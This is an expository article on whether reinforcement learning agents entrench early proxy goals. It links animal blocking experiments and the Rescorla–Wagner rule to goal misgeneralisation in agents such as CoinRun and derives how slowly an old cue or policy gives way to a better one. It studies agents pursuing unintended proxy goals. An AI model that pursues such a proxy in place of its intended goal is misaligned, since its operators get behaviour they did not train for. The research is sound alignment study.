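# Order of learning and the entrenchment of early proxy goals in reinforcement learning

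## What blocking, overshadowing and proxy goals are

Blocking is a finding from the psychology of animal learning. An animal that already has a reliable signal for food or a shock learns little about a second signal that later arrives together with the first. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, uses update rules closely related to the equations psychologists developed to explain blocking. This raises the question of whether a program shows a similar effect if it first learns to pursue something that merely goes along with reward, and keeps pursuing it after training offers a better guide.

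In the video game CoinRun, for example, a character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained programs on a version in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall, and then moved the coin. While the coin stays at the end, "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same points, so a program that has learned to go right would earn no more by going to the coin instead. If training continued on levels with the coin elsewhere, going right would sometimes fail, and going to the coin would earn more. The program might switch at once, slowly or only in part, and having learned to go right first might affect which of these happens.

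### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

The program that acts is the agent, and the world it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action, such as a jump or a step to the right. The environment then gives the agent a number, the reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines the agent's task as maximising the return, which is the total reward over time. Many methods discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a coin worth 10 that the agent reaches after 100 steps adds only about 3.7 to the return, so quicker routes to the coin give a higher return.

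A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that turns the observation into a probability for each possible action, written π_θ(a|s) for action a in situation s. θ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, so any goal the agent seems to have is a pattern in what the network does.

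Training consists of gradient updates. Each update moves all the weights θ a small step along the gradient, the direction that raises the expected return J most steeply: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the size of the step. The training program cannot compute the gradient exactly, so it estimates it from episodes (single runs through a level) that the agent has just played. Roughly, an update makes actions more probable if they led to a better return than expected, and less probable if they led to a worse one.

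To compare reward with what was expected, many methods train a critic, a network or part of a network that predicts from the observation how much reward is still to come. The policy is then called the actor. If the critic predicts 6 and the agent earns 10, the error of +4 makes the actions just taken more probable and moves the critic's next prediction up towards 10. Once the critic predicts 10 and the agent earns 10, the error is zero and both kinds of change fade. The agent therefore learns little about a cue that first appears when the error is already zero.

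Reward changes the agent only through updates. If someone moves the coin after training has ended, the agent keeps following the policy it has, so its behaviour shows what it learned earlier but not whether it could still learn something else. The agent's actions also determine which experience it gets. An agent that always runs right will seldom touch a coin lying elsewhere, and so will seldom receive the reward that could correct it. In a standard blocking experiment, by contrast, the food or shock arrives whatever the animal does. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* therefore treats such experiments as pure prediction and covers the control of behaviour separately. The conditioned animal is a closer match for the critic than for the actor, and an argument that extends blocking to an agent's choices has to account for this difference.

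### Cues, credit and competition

A cue is a feature of the input that a learner can use to predict reward, such as a tone for a rat, or the coin or end wall for a CoinRun agent. Credit is the share of a prediction or choice that the learner bases on a given feature.

A toy critic shows why performance in training doesn't reveal how credit is divided between cues. Its only inputs are whether the wall and the coin are on the screen, and it predicts reward by adding the weights of the cues present. In training the two always appear together and the reward is 10, so any two weights that sum to 10 predict it perfectly, such as 10 for the wall and 0 for the coin, 5 for each, or 0 for the wall and 10 for the coin. Critics with these weights differ only when one cue appears without the other. For the coin alone they predict 0, 5 and 10, respectively, and for the wall alone 10, 5 and 0. An experimenter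 who wants to know how credit is divided therefore has to present one cue without the other.

The division a learner arrives at depends partly on salience, meaning how fast a feature gains weight during training, other things equal. In the standard model of conditioning, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, salience is a fixed number set by the intensity of the stimulus, as Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) describe in their paper on *PALMS*, a simulator for conditioning models. In later models, attention to a cue can rise or fall with experience. For a neural network, salience depends on the architecture and on how the feature appears in the input. A wall that fills one side of the screen may well be easier to pick up than a small coin.

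Overshadowing is weak learning about a cue because a stronger cue accompanies it from the start. In the toy critic, if the wall's weight grows four times as fast as the coin's, the prediction reaches 10 with weights of 8 and 2, and there learning stops. Blocking is weak learning about a cue because a cue learned earlier already predicts the outcome. If the critic has met the wall alone and given it a weight of 10, a coin that appears later beside the wall gains nothing. The standard demonstration is the psychologist Leon Kamin's, with rats that learned to fear a noise before a light joined it. (Blocking in this sense has nothing to do with training in blocks, the practice of presenting tasks one after another.)

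In *Selectivity in associative learning*, Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014) distinguish blocking from overshadowing by the history of the competing cue, which has already been paired with the outcome in blocking but starts out neutral in overshadowing. They also explain why experimenters often use an overshadowing group as the control for blocking. If a blocked animal is compared with one trained on the light alone, its weaker learning reflects both the presence of a competing cue and the fact that it learned about that cue first. Comparing it with an animal trained on noise and light together from the start isolates the effect of order. For a neural network, the informative comparison is likewise a copy trained on both features from the start.

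By this standard, Langosco and colleagues' coin game is not a blocking experiment. The coin is present from the first episode, so overshadowing alone could lead a learner to credit the right-hand side. The distinction is less sharp within a single training run, though. If the right-hand side is the more salient feature, it may take most of the credit early on, and the coin then has to gain weight when little error remains, much as if the experimenter had introduced it late. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires an experiment that controls when each feature is introduced.

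### Redundant cues and better cues

In a blocking experiment, the added cue is redundant. It gives the animal no new information about whether a shock will come, because the first cue already predicts it (Jones and Pearce, 2014, *The fate of redundant cues*). Ignoring the added cue therefore causes no mistakes. The cue can stop being redundant if the outcome changes when it is added, for instance if the shock becomes stronger, or if the old cue starts to predict wrongly. Renewed learning about the added cue under these conditions is called unblocking.

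Whether a cue is redundant depends on the cues that appear with it, as well as on how often the outcome follows it. Jones and Pearce describe a design by Wagner and colleagues with two groups of rats, in which the outcome follows a cue X on half of its trials in both groups. In one group, X always appears with either A, which the outcome always follows, or B, which it never follows. X is redundant there because A and B already predict the outcome. In the other group, the outcome follows half of the trials with A and half of the trials with B, so X is as informative as A or B.

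A new cue is better than the old one if following it earns more reward or if it predicts reward more accurately. How much better depends on the disagreement rate ε, the share of training cases in which the two cues point to different answers. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, ε is 0 and the coin is redundant for an agent that goes right. If the coin is elsewhere in 5 levels out of 100, ε is 0.05. Going right then earns an average of 9.5 points per level, while going to the coin earns 10, assuming no discounting and that an agent going right never hits a coin elsewhere by accident.

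Even the small step from 0 to 0.05 changes what persistence would mean. A learner that stays with the old cue when the new one is redundant loses no reward, so nothing in the rewards shifts credit to the new one. If the new cue is better, staying with the old one leads to failures, and each failure produces an error that an update can use. Blocking in the strict sense concerns the redundant case. It occurs because the outcome is already well predicted, and disagreements between the cues disturb that condition. Blocking alone therefore doesn't show that an early goal will outlast a better one. Equations and experiments are needed to determine how much a small number of disagreements disturbs the condition.

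### From cues to proxy goals

A cue is part of the agent's input, whereas "goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, without implying that it wants anything. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward that the designers trained on and "behavioural objective" for the reward that the agent appears to optimise. An agent that credits its reward mostly to the right-hand end of the level will behave as if its objective were to get there.

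A proxy goal earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it in other situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this by sorting levels into two kinds. In their example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese usually lies in one corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. If training uses only non-distinguishing levels, a policy that is best for the proxy cannot earn more reward by switching to the intended goal. The share of distinguishing levels plays much the same role for goals as ε does for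 cues.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. It differs from ordinary failure because the agent keeps its skills. In an unfamiliar game level, for example, the agent might clear every pit but head to the wrong place, rather than fall into the first pit. This can happen even when the reward is well specified, as in CoinRun, where the reward is always for reaching the coin.

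Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the goal it stands in for. It may rest on simpler features, or on features the network tends to pick up, and it may provide more frequent feedback than a rare final reward. Neither reason depends on the order of learning. An agent can end up with a proxy goal because the proxy was salient, even if no early learning shut out a rival goal, so the claim that early goals become entrenched is a separate one.

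### Three meanings of entrenchment

A feature or goal is entrenched when it keeps its credit after a better one becomes available during training. People who say that an early goal "is entrenched" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

They may mean that the agent learns the new feature more slowly. Researchers can test this by counting the updates an agent needs before it uses the coin reliably, and comparing that number with the number for an agent that never had the early training. Slower learning need not change the end point, since an agent that takes twice as long may still finish with all its credit on the coin.

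They may mean that the old feature still steers behaviour where it conflicts with the new one. One can test this by putting the coin at one end of the level and the old target at the other, and recording where the agent goes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a test of this type on maze agents trained on one or two target objects, and they treat the persistence of old values separately from the inhibition of new ones. The two need not occur together. If a second stage of training never shows the old target, the agent could learn the new target at full speed and still run to the old one when it reappears, because no update ever penalised doing so. It would be a much stronger finding if the old preference survived repeated correction, but a choice test can't distinguish these cases unless one also knows what the second stage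 contained.

Or they may mean only that the old feature leaves a trace in the network's representations, the patterns of internal activity that an observation produces. Researchers can look for a trace by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the feature off those patterns. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. A CoinRun agent, for example, has to get around walls, so it has reason to represent them whatever its goal. A trace could still matter later, for instance by letting the old behaviour return quickly under new training, but that would need a separate test.

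Psychologists face a similar difficulty with animals. A rat that does not respond to the light may have failed to learn about it, or may have learned and not shown it, so Boddez and colleagues describe competition between cues as leaving a relation "poorly learned or poorly expressed". With a network, researchers can at least inspect the weights and rerun the training with the stages in a different order.

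## Kamin's blocking experiment and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Psychologists long assumed that an animal will learn to expect a shock after any signal that regularly comes just before it. Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a paper for a symposium in May 1967, described conditions in which rats do not. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which grew out of his results, makes exact predictions about how the order of training affects what an animal learns about each of two cues. Animals follow those predictions less reliably than the rule's fame suggests, and several rival theories explain results that it cannot.

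### The experiment

Kamin measured fear by how much it reduced hungry rats' bar pressing for food pellets. Once the rats had learned to press at a steady rate, they received four training trials a day. On each trial, a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock of 1 milliampere, whatever the rat was doing. The cue was an 80-decibel noise, a light in the ceiling of an otherwise dark box, or a compound of the two.

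Kamin scored each trial by dividing the number of bar presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. This suppression ratio is 0.50 if the cue makes no difference and 0 if the rat stops pressing during the cue. A rat that presses 40 times before the cue and 10 times during it has a ratio of 0.20. At the end, Kamin presented the light alone to each rat, without shock.

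| Training, in order | Median ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 compound trials | 0.05 |
| 16 noise trials, then 8 compound trials | 0.45 |
| 24 noise trials | 0.44 |
| 8 compound trials, then 16 noise trials | 0.25 |

Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start almost stopped pressing when the light came on. Rats that had first learned about the noise barely reacted to the light, although they had had the same eight pairings of light and shock. They behaved like rats that had never seen the light before the test. These last two groups scored slightly below 0.50 because a new light mildly disturbs any rat. Each group had 8 to 20 rats.

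The last group in the table had the same trials as the blocked group in the opposite order, and it feared the light more. It feared the light less than the group that had only compound trials, but Kamin attributed this difference, based on further control groups, to the four days that passed before the last group's test.

Kamin's companion paper from April 1967, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, reports that rats given only 4 noise trials before the compound showed partial blocking, with a ratio of 0.26 to the light. After full noise training, giving 24 compound trials instead of 8 left the ratio at 0.45. But the blocking disappeared if the rats heard the noise 12 times without shock before the compound trials began. The noise therefore had to predict the shock when the light was introduced, and having been trained first was not enough.

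### The rule and two worked examples

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed that on every trial the strength of each cue present changes by

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

V_i is the associative strength of cue i, or how strongly that cue alone predicts the outcome, and ΔV_i is its change on one trial. α_i is the salience of the cue, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest total strength that the outcome can support, which is higher for a stronger shock and zero on trials without one. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so the bracketed term is the difference between what happened and what the cues jointly predicted. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

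The sum was the new element. Earlier rules compared λ with the cue's own strength, as Fixman and colleagues explain, and under such a rule a light would gain strength as if the noise were not there. (The update is also a step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error, which is the link to neural networks.)

With λ at 1 and αβ at 0.2 for both cues, the equation produces blocking. The noise alone reaches a strength of 0.20 after one trial, 0.36 after two and 0.97 after 16. When the light is then added, the two cues split the remaining error of 0.03, so the light ends at about 0.01. After only 4 noise trials, the noise is at 0.59, which leaves 0.41 to split, and eight compound trials bring the light to 0.20. Without any noise training, the light reaches 0.49. Kamin's ratios for these three conditions were 0.45, 0.26 and 0.05, which match the model's order. Only the order can be compared,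 because the equation does not specify how strength turns into bar pressing. The equation also explains why extra compound trials did not help, since the cues could only split the same 0.03.

Overshadowing follows from the same equation. If two new cues always appear together, the same error updates both on every trial, so their gains are always in the ratio α₁ : α₂. Learning stops when their strengths add up to λ, leaving the first cue with a strength of λα₁/(α₁ + α₂). The toy critic's weights of 8 and 2 fit this formula with λ = 10 and saliences in the ratio 4 to 1. Kamin saw a similarly uneven division when he paired the light with a faint 50-decibel noise. After eight trials, the suppression ratio was 0.03 to the light and 0.42 to the noise.

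Kamin also found that this overshadowing disappeared with a shock of 4 milliamperes. This is harder to explain with the equation, because β affects both cues equally and so doesn't change their final shares. One possible explanation is that a stronger shock has a larger λ, and even a small share of it may be enough to stop a rat from pressing. Kamin's own explanation was that rats normally learn about the strong cue first, and it then blocks the weak one, but with an intense shock they learn about both too quickly for either to block the other.

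The equation also predicted the overexpectation effect, which simply counting rewards would not predict. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes how an experimenter trains two cues separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together with the usual single reward. The combined prediction is 2, so the error is −1 and both cues lose strength even though the reward continues. Animals do respond less to each cue after such training. Successes like this led researchers to use the equation outside animal learning, and Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications to social psychology, category learning and colour aftereffects.

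### Unblocking and salience

If blocking occurs because the shock is already predicted, changing the shock should undo it. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes as the light was added to the noise, the suppression ratio to the light was 0.14, compared with 0.45 when the shock stayed at 1 milliampere. The strength of the shock alone does not explain this, because rats that received 4 milliamperes throughout still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36. In the equation, a larger λ creates a new prediction error. If λ rises from 1 to 2, the noise and the light split about 1 unit of new associative strength equally.

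The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains another of Kamin's results less well. He gave rats an extra shock five seconds after the normal one on each compound trial, and they then learned about the light. A larger λ or β should also speed up learning in untrained rats, but the extra shock did not. Kamin suggested that an animal forms an association only when an unexpected shock makes it look back over what has just happened.

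The theories' predictions differ more clearly when the outcome decreases. A shock weaker than expected makes the error negative, so an added cue should, under the equation, acquire negative strength and come to signal safety. Haggbloom (1984), in *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem*, reviews conflicting evidence. Wagner and colleagues found in 1980 that a surprising decrease in shock did not unblock the added cue, which is consistent with the equation. But Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh had produced unblocking in 1976 by omitting an expected second shock.

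In Haggbloom's experiment, 60 rats had to run down an alley for food, so the reward depended on their behaviour. Rats that could already tell rewarded from unrewarded runs by other cues failed to learn about the alley's brightness when it was added as a cue. A surprising change in the reward weakened this blocking, an effect called unblocking. Blocking is therefore not confined to experiments in which the animal waits for an outcome. Haggbloom knew of no unequivocal earlier case of unblocking in tasks where the reward depends on behaviour.

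A more salient second cue gains more strength despite blocking. Fixman and colleagues simulated an experiment in which cue A precedes a shock 12 times and then appears four times with a new cue B, while two new control cues, C and D, appear together four times. With their settings (λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and α = 0.15), the equation gives B a strength of about 0.075 and D about 0.19. Doubling the salience of B and D raises these values to 0.13 and 0.34. B's strength nearly doubles, but blocking relative to the control is unchanged. B has 39 per cent of D's strength in both cases, which is the share of the initial error left after A's 12 trials. In the equation, early training determines how much error remains when the new cue appears, and salience separately determines how much of that error the new cue takes up.

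The remaining way to produce unblocking is to make the old cue predict wrongly, and Kamin tested this too. After 16 pairings of noise and shock, he gave the rats 16 more trials that alternated between noise with light, which ended in a shock, and noise alone, which did not. Only the light distinguished the two kinds of trial. Rats without the earlier noise training learned the difference quickly and had a suppression ratio of 0.13 to the light. The pretrained rats kept fearing the noise on both kinds of trial and showed no fear of the light at the test.

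This experiment came closest to testing whether an early cue outlasts a better one, and Kamin's rats relied on the old cue for longer than the equation would predict. Each noise trial without shock lowers the strength of the noise, so the next compound trial produces a prediction error that strengthens the light as well as the noise. With the learning rate used above for both kinds of trial, eight of each would raise the light's strength to about 0.4. A lower rate for trials without shock would bring the prediction closer to the rats' behavior. The experiment ended too early to show whether the rats would have caught up with the prediction, so it is evidence of slow learning rather than of a permanent preference.

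### Failures to find blocking

By 1967 Kamin had used more than 1,000 rats, and he called blocking robust and easy to reproduce. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (2016), Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents, none of which produced blocking. They complained that nobody could say in advance which conditions would produce it, but they did not conclude that the effect is unreal.

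In a 2018 commentary, Soto answered that existing theory does supply such a condition, namely whether the two cues belong to the same sense. Ten of the 15 experiments used cues from the same sense, whereas Kamin's noise and light belonged to different ones. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, the team's reply, denies that the results were to be expected. Even if Soto is right about those ten experiments, the other five still need an explanation.

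Other laboratories still obtain blocking. Mahmud, Petrov and colleagues (2019), in *The serial blocking effect*, found it with 12 rats per group, using a light, a clicker and a mild shock. It is therefore more useful to find out when blocking occurs and when it doesn't. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list conditions that weaken the related effect of overshadowing in rats: long training, long cues, short gaps between trials and a weak relation between cue and outcome. The effect of long training is surprising, because under the Rescorla–Wagner rule more training brings the cues closer to their final, unequal shares of associative strength.

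Short gaps between trials matter less if the animal has some control over when trials start. Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021), in *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, trained pairs of rats with gaps of only about ten seconds. One rat in each pair could start a trial by poking its nose into a port. Its partner received the same cues and sugar water at the same times but could not control the timing. All the rats first learned that one visual cue preceded the reward and another did not. Each visual cue then appeared with its own new sound, and the reward followed both combinations. Only the rats that started their own trials showed blocking, which here means a weaker response to the sound that accompanied the already reliable cue.

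In a second task, the same team tested whether rats would respond more to a sound that was often followed by reward or to one that added information to the other cues. One sound preceded reward on 75 per cent of its trials, but a reliable visual cue was always present on those trials too. The other preceded reward on only 25 per cent of its trials, but on those it was the only signal. The rats that controlled the timing came to respond more to the second sound, as they should if cues compete. The passive rats did not, although they had learned the visual cues, so inattention alone does not explain the difference. The experiments were small, with eight rats per group, and the rats in control chose when a trial began but not whether reward followed. The results show that acting can strengthen competition between cues, but not that blocking governs the choice of actions.

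Individual rats also differ in whether they show blocking. When a lever signals food, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach and handle the lever, while goal-trackers go straight to the place where the food arrives. Aggarwal (2019), in *The Role of Ventral Tegmental Area and Nucleus Accumbens*, classified rats from earlier experiments as one or the other and found blocking in the sign-trackers but not in the goal-trackers. Earlier research had found that an expected reward produces a weak dopamine response in sign-trackers and a strong one in goal-trackers. Dopamine cells are thought to signal prediction error, so in goal-trackers an error signal may persist after the reward has become predictable, which would allow them to learn about the second cue.

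In support of this reading, blocking became weaker when Aggarwal prevented the inhibition that normally quiets these cells during compound training. The comparison of the two types of rat is a reanalysis rather than a planned test, but if it holds, whether an experiment finds blocking at all could depend on the mix of animals in its sample.

These failures concern how closely rats follow the equation. A program that uses the equation to update its predictions will show blocking whenever the conditions for it are met, so doubts about whether rats follow the equation do not automatically apply to the program.

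### Rival accounts of cue competition

Pearce and Hall (1980) divide theories of blocking into two groups. In one, the outcome becomes less effective at producing learning, and in the other, the cue does. The Rescorla–Wagner rule belongs to the first group, because a predicted shock produces no error. Attention theories belong to the second. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend to the best available predictor, so they lose interest in a light that predicts nothing beyond what the noise does. Pearce and Hall proposed almost the reverse, that animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. In the later version that Fixman and colleagues implement, the new value of α, the attention to a cue, is γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ)α after each trial. This is a running average of recent errors, in which γ sets the weight of the latest one. If the noise already predicts the shock,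 the errors are small and attention to the light fades.

Both attention theories imply that an animal should learn normally about the light on the first compound trial, because it has not yet learned that the light is redundant. Kamin's data give this some support. After blocked training, he gave rats four trials of light and shock without the noise, a more sensitive test than a single presentation. The blocked rats had a median ratio of 0.28, against 0.38 for rats that had experienced only the noise, so they had learned something about the light. Rats given just one compound trial also scored 0.28, which means all of this learning came from the first trial.

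The equation can accommodate that result if the light's sudden appearance disturbs the rat's expectation of shock and so creates a small error. In 153 rats with full noise training, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when the light first accompanied the noise, which is evidence of such a disturbance. Mahmud and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by presenting the clicker after the light instead of together with it, so that they could measure fear of the clicker during training. Pretrained rats already feared the clicker less than controls did on the second trial. They must therefore have learned less than normal on the first trial, which favours the error account.

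Attention theories explain latent inhibition better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. Latent inhibition is the finding that animals learn slowly about a cue they have often met without any outcome. Under the rule, such a cue has zero strength and no outcome follows it, so there is no prediction error and the exposure should change nothing. Attention theories explain the slow learning by proposing that the animal has stopped attending to the cue.

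In a third type of theory, developed by the psychologist Ralph Miller and colleagues, the cues compete at the test. The rat does learn that the light precedes shock, but the light also reminds it of the noise, and it responds only to the extent that the light signals shock better than the noise does. Extinguishing fear of the noise after training should then reveal the hidden fear of the light, whereas under the Rescorla–Wagner equation the strength of an absent cue cannot change. The evidence is mixed. Kamin presented the noise 12 times without shock after compound training and found the block intact. *Learning to predict* cites later work by Blaisdell and colleagues in which the same kind of treatment did restore the response. A blocked learner may therefore not lack the association, which could reappear without new training on the cue.

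Backward blocking is a related problem for the equation. Here the compound comes first and one of its cues is then trained alone, after which the response to the other cue weakens although the learner has not met it again. Kamin's last group had this design, but his controls pointed to the delay as the cause of its weaker fear. Dayan and Kakade, in *Explaining Away in Weight Space* (2000), account for backward blocking with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating unknown quantities from noisy observations. Their learner keeps a best guess for the weight of each cue, along with its uncertainty about each weight and the way the uncertainties are linked. If w is the list of weights, x marks which cues are present, r is the reward, Σ is the table of uncertainties and τ² is the noise in the reward, the update is

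Δw = Σx (r − w·x) / (x·Σx + τ²)

The last bracket in the numerator is the Rescorla–Wagner error. The new term, Σ, determines how much each cue's associative strength changes, even if the cue is absent.

Suppose both weights start at 0, each with an uncertainty of 1, and r and τ² are both 1. One trial with a light and a sound together raises both weights to 0.33. The learner now has evidence about the sum of the weights but not about how to divide it, so the uncertainties become linked, and if the light is worth more, the sound must be worth less. On a second trial, with the light alone, the reward exceeds the prediction by 0.67, so the light's weight rises to 0.60 and the absent sound's weight falls to 0.20. In Dayan and Kakade's simulation, 20 trials with both stimuli brought both weights to about 0.5, and 20 trials with the light alone then moved them towards 1 for the light and 0 for the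 sound.

Swapping the two trials in this small example still gives final weights of 0.60 and 0.20, because a Kalman filter that assumes constant weights reaches the same estimates whatever the order of the trials. Order can change the result under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In the earlier example, the light ended at 0.01 if the noise trials came first, but it would keep its 0.49 if they came afterwards. Lasting effects of order are therefore a property of simple error correction, not of all learning from prediction errors, since the filter also learns from errors but tracks the uncertainty remaining in its estimates. Dayan and Kakade let the true weights drift over time, which brings back some effect of order because recent trials count for more.

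In *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* (2024), Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of pictures. The main task was to judge as fast as possible whether the second object was electronic. Unknown to the volunteers, the first picture predicted the second, and faster answers to expected pictures showed what they had learned. The team found backward blocking but no ordinary, forward blocking. This result does not neatly fit either the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which predicts only forward blocking, or the filter, which predicts both. An attention theory of Mackintosh's kind cannot explain backward blocking, because both cues receive equal attention while they appear together. Dayan and Kakade acknowledge that backward blocking is less consistent in animals than in people.

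In the filter, each observation of a cue reduces the uncertainty about its weight, which makes later changes to that weight smaller. After a single trial with the light alone, for instance, the uncertainty about the light is half that about the sound, so on a compound trial the light's weight changes half as much as the sound's. A cue that has reliably predicted the outcome over many trials therefore loses its weight slowly when it stops doing so. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, where α stays fixed, a cue loses strength just as fast after a thousand successful trials as after the few dozen needed to reach λ.

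## What the equations predict when a better predictor appears

In Kamin's basic experiment, the light was redundant, and the rats learned little about it. An agent in training may encounter a new cue that predicts slightly better than the one it already uses. For a simple critic, we can calculate how long it will keep relying on the old cue, which depends mainly on how often the two cues disagree. For a policy, this time also depends on how confident the agent has become, and it can be far longer.

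### The Rescorla–Wagner rule as gradient descent

Suppose a critic predicts the reward r as a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and training reduces the squared error L = ½(r − w·x)². The slope of L with respect to the weight w_i is −x_i(r − w·x). Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, with step size η:

Δw_i = η x_i (r − w·x)

*Learning to predict* shows that this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the reward r in place of λ, η in place of αβ, and an input of 0 for an absent cue. Salience corresponds to the size of the input. A cue whose input is s when present contributes s·w_i to the prediction, and this contribution changes by ηs² times the error, so doubling the input makes the cue four times as salient.

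A linear critic trained this way must show blocking, because all its cues share one error, and that error is zero once cue A predicts the reward.

*Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) describes a recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back into each other, that shows blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation, but the shared error was built into the model. In the two-cue experiments, each cue had its own population of neurons, which learned to predict the outcome separately. The model then added the two expectations, E = E₁ + E₂, and used the surprise, 1 − E, to set the learning rate for both populations. After 100 trials with the first cue alone, E was close to 1, so learning had almost stopped when the second cue arrived. The result is therefore not evidence that recurrent networks develop blocking on their own.

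### The half-life of an old cue

Each cue now takes the value +1 or −1. Earlier training has given A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. From now on, the reward always equals B, and A disagrees with B in a fraction ε of cases.

When the cues agree, the prediction is correct and nothing changes. When they disagree, the critic predicts the wrong sign, and the error has size 2w_A. The update takes 2ηw_A away from A and gives the same amount to B. The two weights therefore still add up to 1, and the cases of agreement still produce no error. On average, A loses a fraction 2εη of its weight per update, so after t updates the average weights are

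A = e^(−2εηt) and B = 1 − e^(−2εηt)

A's credit has a half-life of ln 2/(2εη). With η = 0.01, this is about 347 updates at ε = 0.1 and about 3,470 at ε = 0.01. Each half-life includes about 35 disagreements, so the decay depends on how many disagreements the critic has been trained on. Blocking is permanent only at ε = 0, where there are no disagreements and the half-life is infinite.

A's weight falls gradually, but a test that measures only the sign of the prediction would show a sudden switch. Whenever A and B conflict, the sign follows A until A's weight falls below B's, which happens after one half-life, and follows B from then on.

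A control critic that starts with both weights at zero and trains on both cues together shows how much of this delay comes from the order of learning. At ε = 0.01, its weight for A rises to about 0.47 within about 230 updates, because A is right 99% of the time. The weight then declines at the same rate as in the pretrained critic, at about half the level. Pretraining on A therefore delays the decline by about one half-life and has no other lasting effect. The decline is slow because the cues rarely disagree, and it would be slow even without pretraining.

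The delay grows if the better cue is less salient. For example, A's step size might stay at 0.01 while B's is only 0.001. After a disagreement, A's weight has then fallen by more than B's has risen, so the prediction is too weak the next time the cues agree. Correcting that error restores most of A's lost weight, because A learns faster. At ε = 0.01, the half-life rises from 3,470 updates to about 19,000. An agent could face this longer delay if a coin is harder to pick out than a wall.

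These figures are for the case where B is always right. If B also made mistakes, A might carry information that B lacks, and the best weight for A would then be above zero.

### Why a policy is harder to correct

A policy chooses actions and does not predict reward, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose the agent sees the same two cues and chooses between two actions, +1 and −1. It receives a reward of 1 if its action matches B and 0 otherwise. If π is the probability of the right action and v = ln(π/(1 − π)) is its log-odds, the expected reward is π, and its slope with respect to v is π(1 − π).

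A critic used purely as a baseline does not alter this slope. Training subtracts the critic's prediction b from the reward and multiplies the result by 1 − π after a right action and by −π after a wrong one. The average update is

π(1 − b)(1 − π) + (1 − π)(0 − b)(−π) = π(1 − π)

and b has cancelled out. Take a disagreement in which the agent follows A with probability 0.99, so that π = 0.01. A critic that still credits A predicts a reward of 1. Each failure then brings a correction of 0.01, and the rare successes bring none. A critic that predicts 0 brings no correction after failures and one of 0.99 after each rare success. The average is 0.0099 in both cases. Blocking in the critic therefore does not, on average, cause blocking in the policy.

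The factor π(1 − π) can itself cause it. The factor is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.0099 at π = 0.99, so an agent that already acts correctly 99 per cent of the time adds weight to a redundant cue about 25 times more slowly than an undecided agent does. The factor is just as small at π = 0.01, when the agent is confident and wrong. A confident mistake produces the largest error in the critic but one of the smallest average updates in the policy, because the agent rarely tries the action that would have been rewarded.

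The table shows how many updates along the average gradient an agent needs before it follows B in half of the disagreements, with η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The last column is for a learner that is told the right action and minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. For this learner, the slope is 1 − π, which is largest for confident mistakes.

| Starting probability of following A | Updates, learning from reward | Updates, told the right action |
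|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,600 | 1,500 |
| 0.99 | 54,000 | 2,800 |
| 0.999 | 506,000 | 4,000 |

With ε = 0.01, every figure is ten times larger. The middle column is (v₀ + sinh v₀)/(εη), where v₀ is the log-odds of following A at the start. For a confident agent, this grows roughly in proportion to the agent's odds of following A. An agent without earlier training starts at the halfway point, so the whole delay in this example is due to the order of learning.

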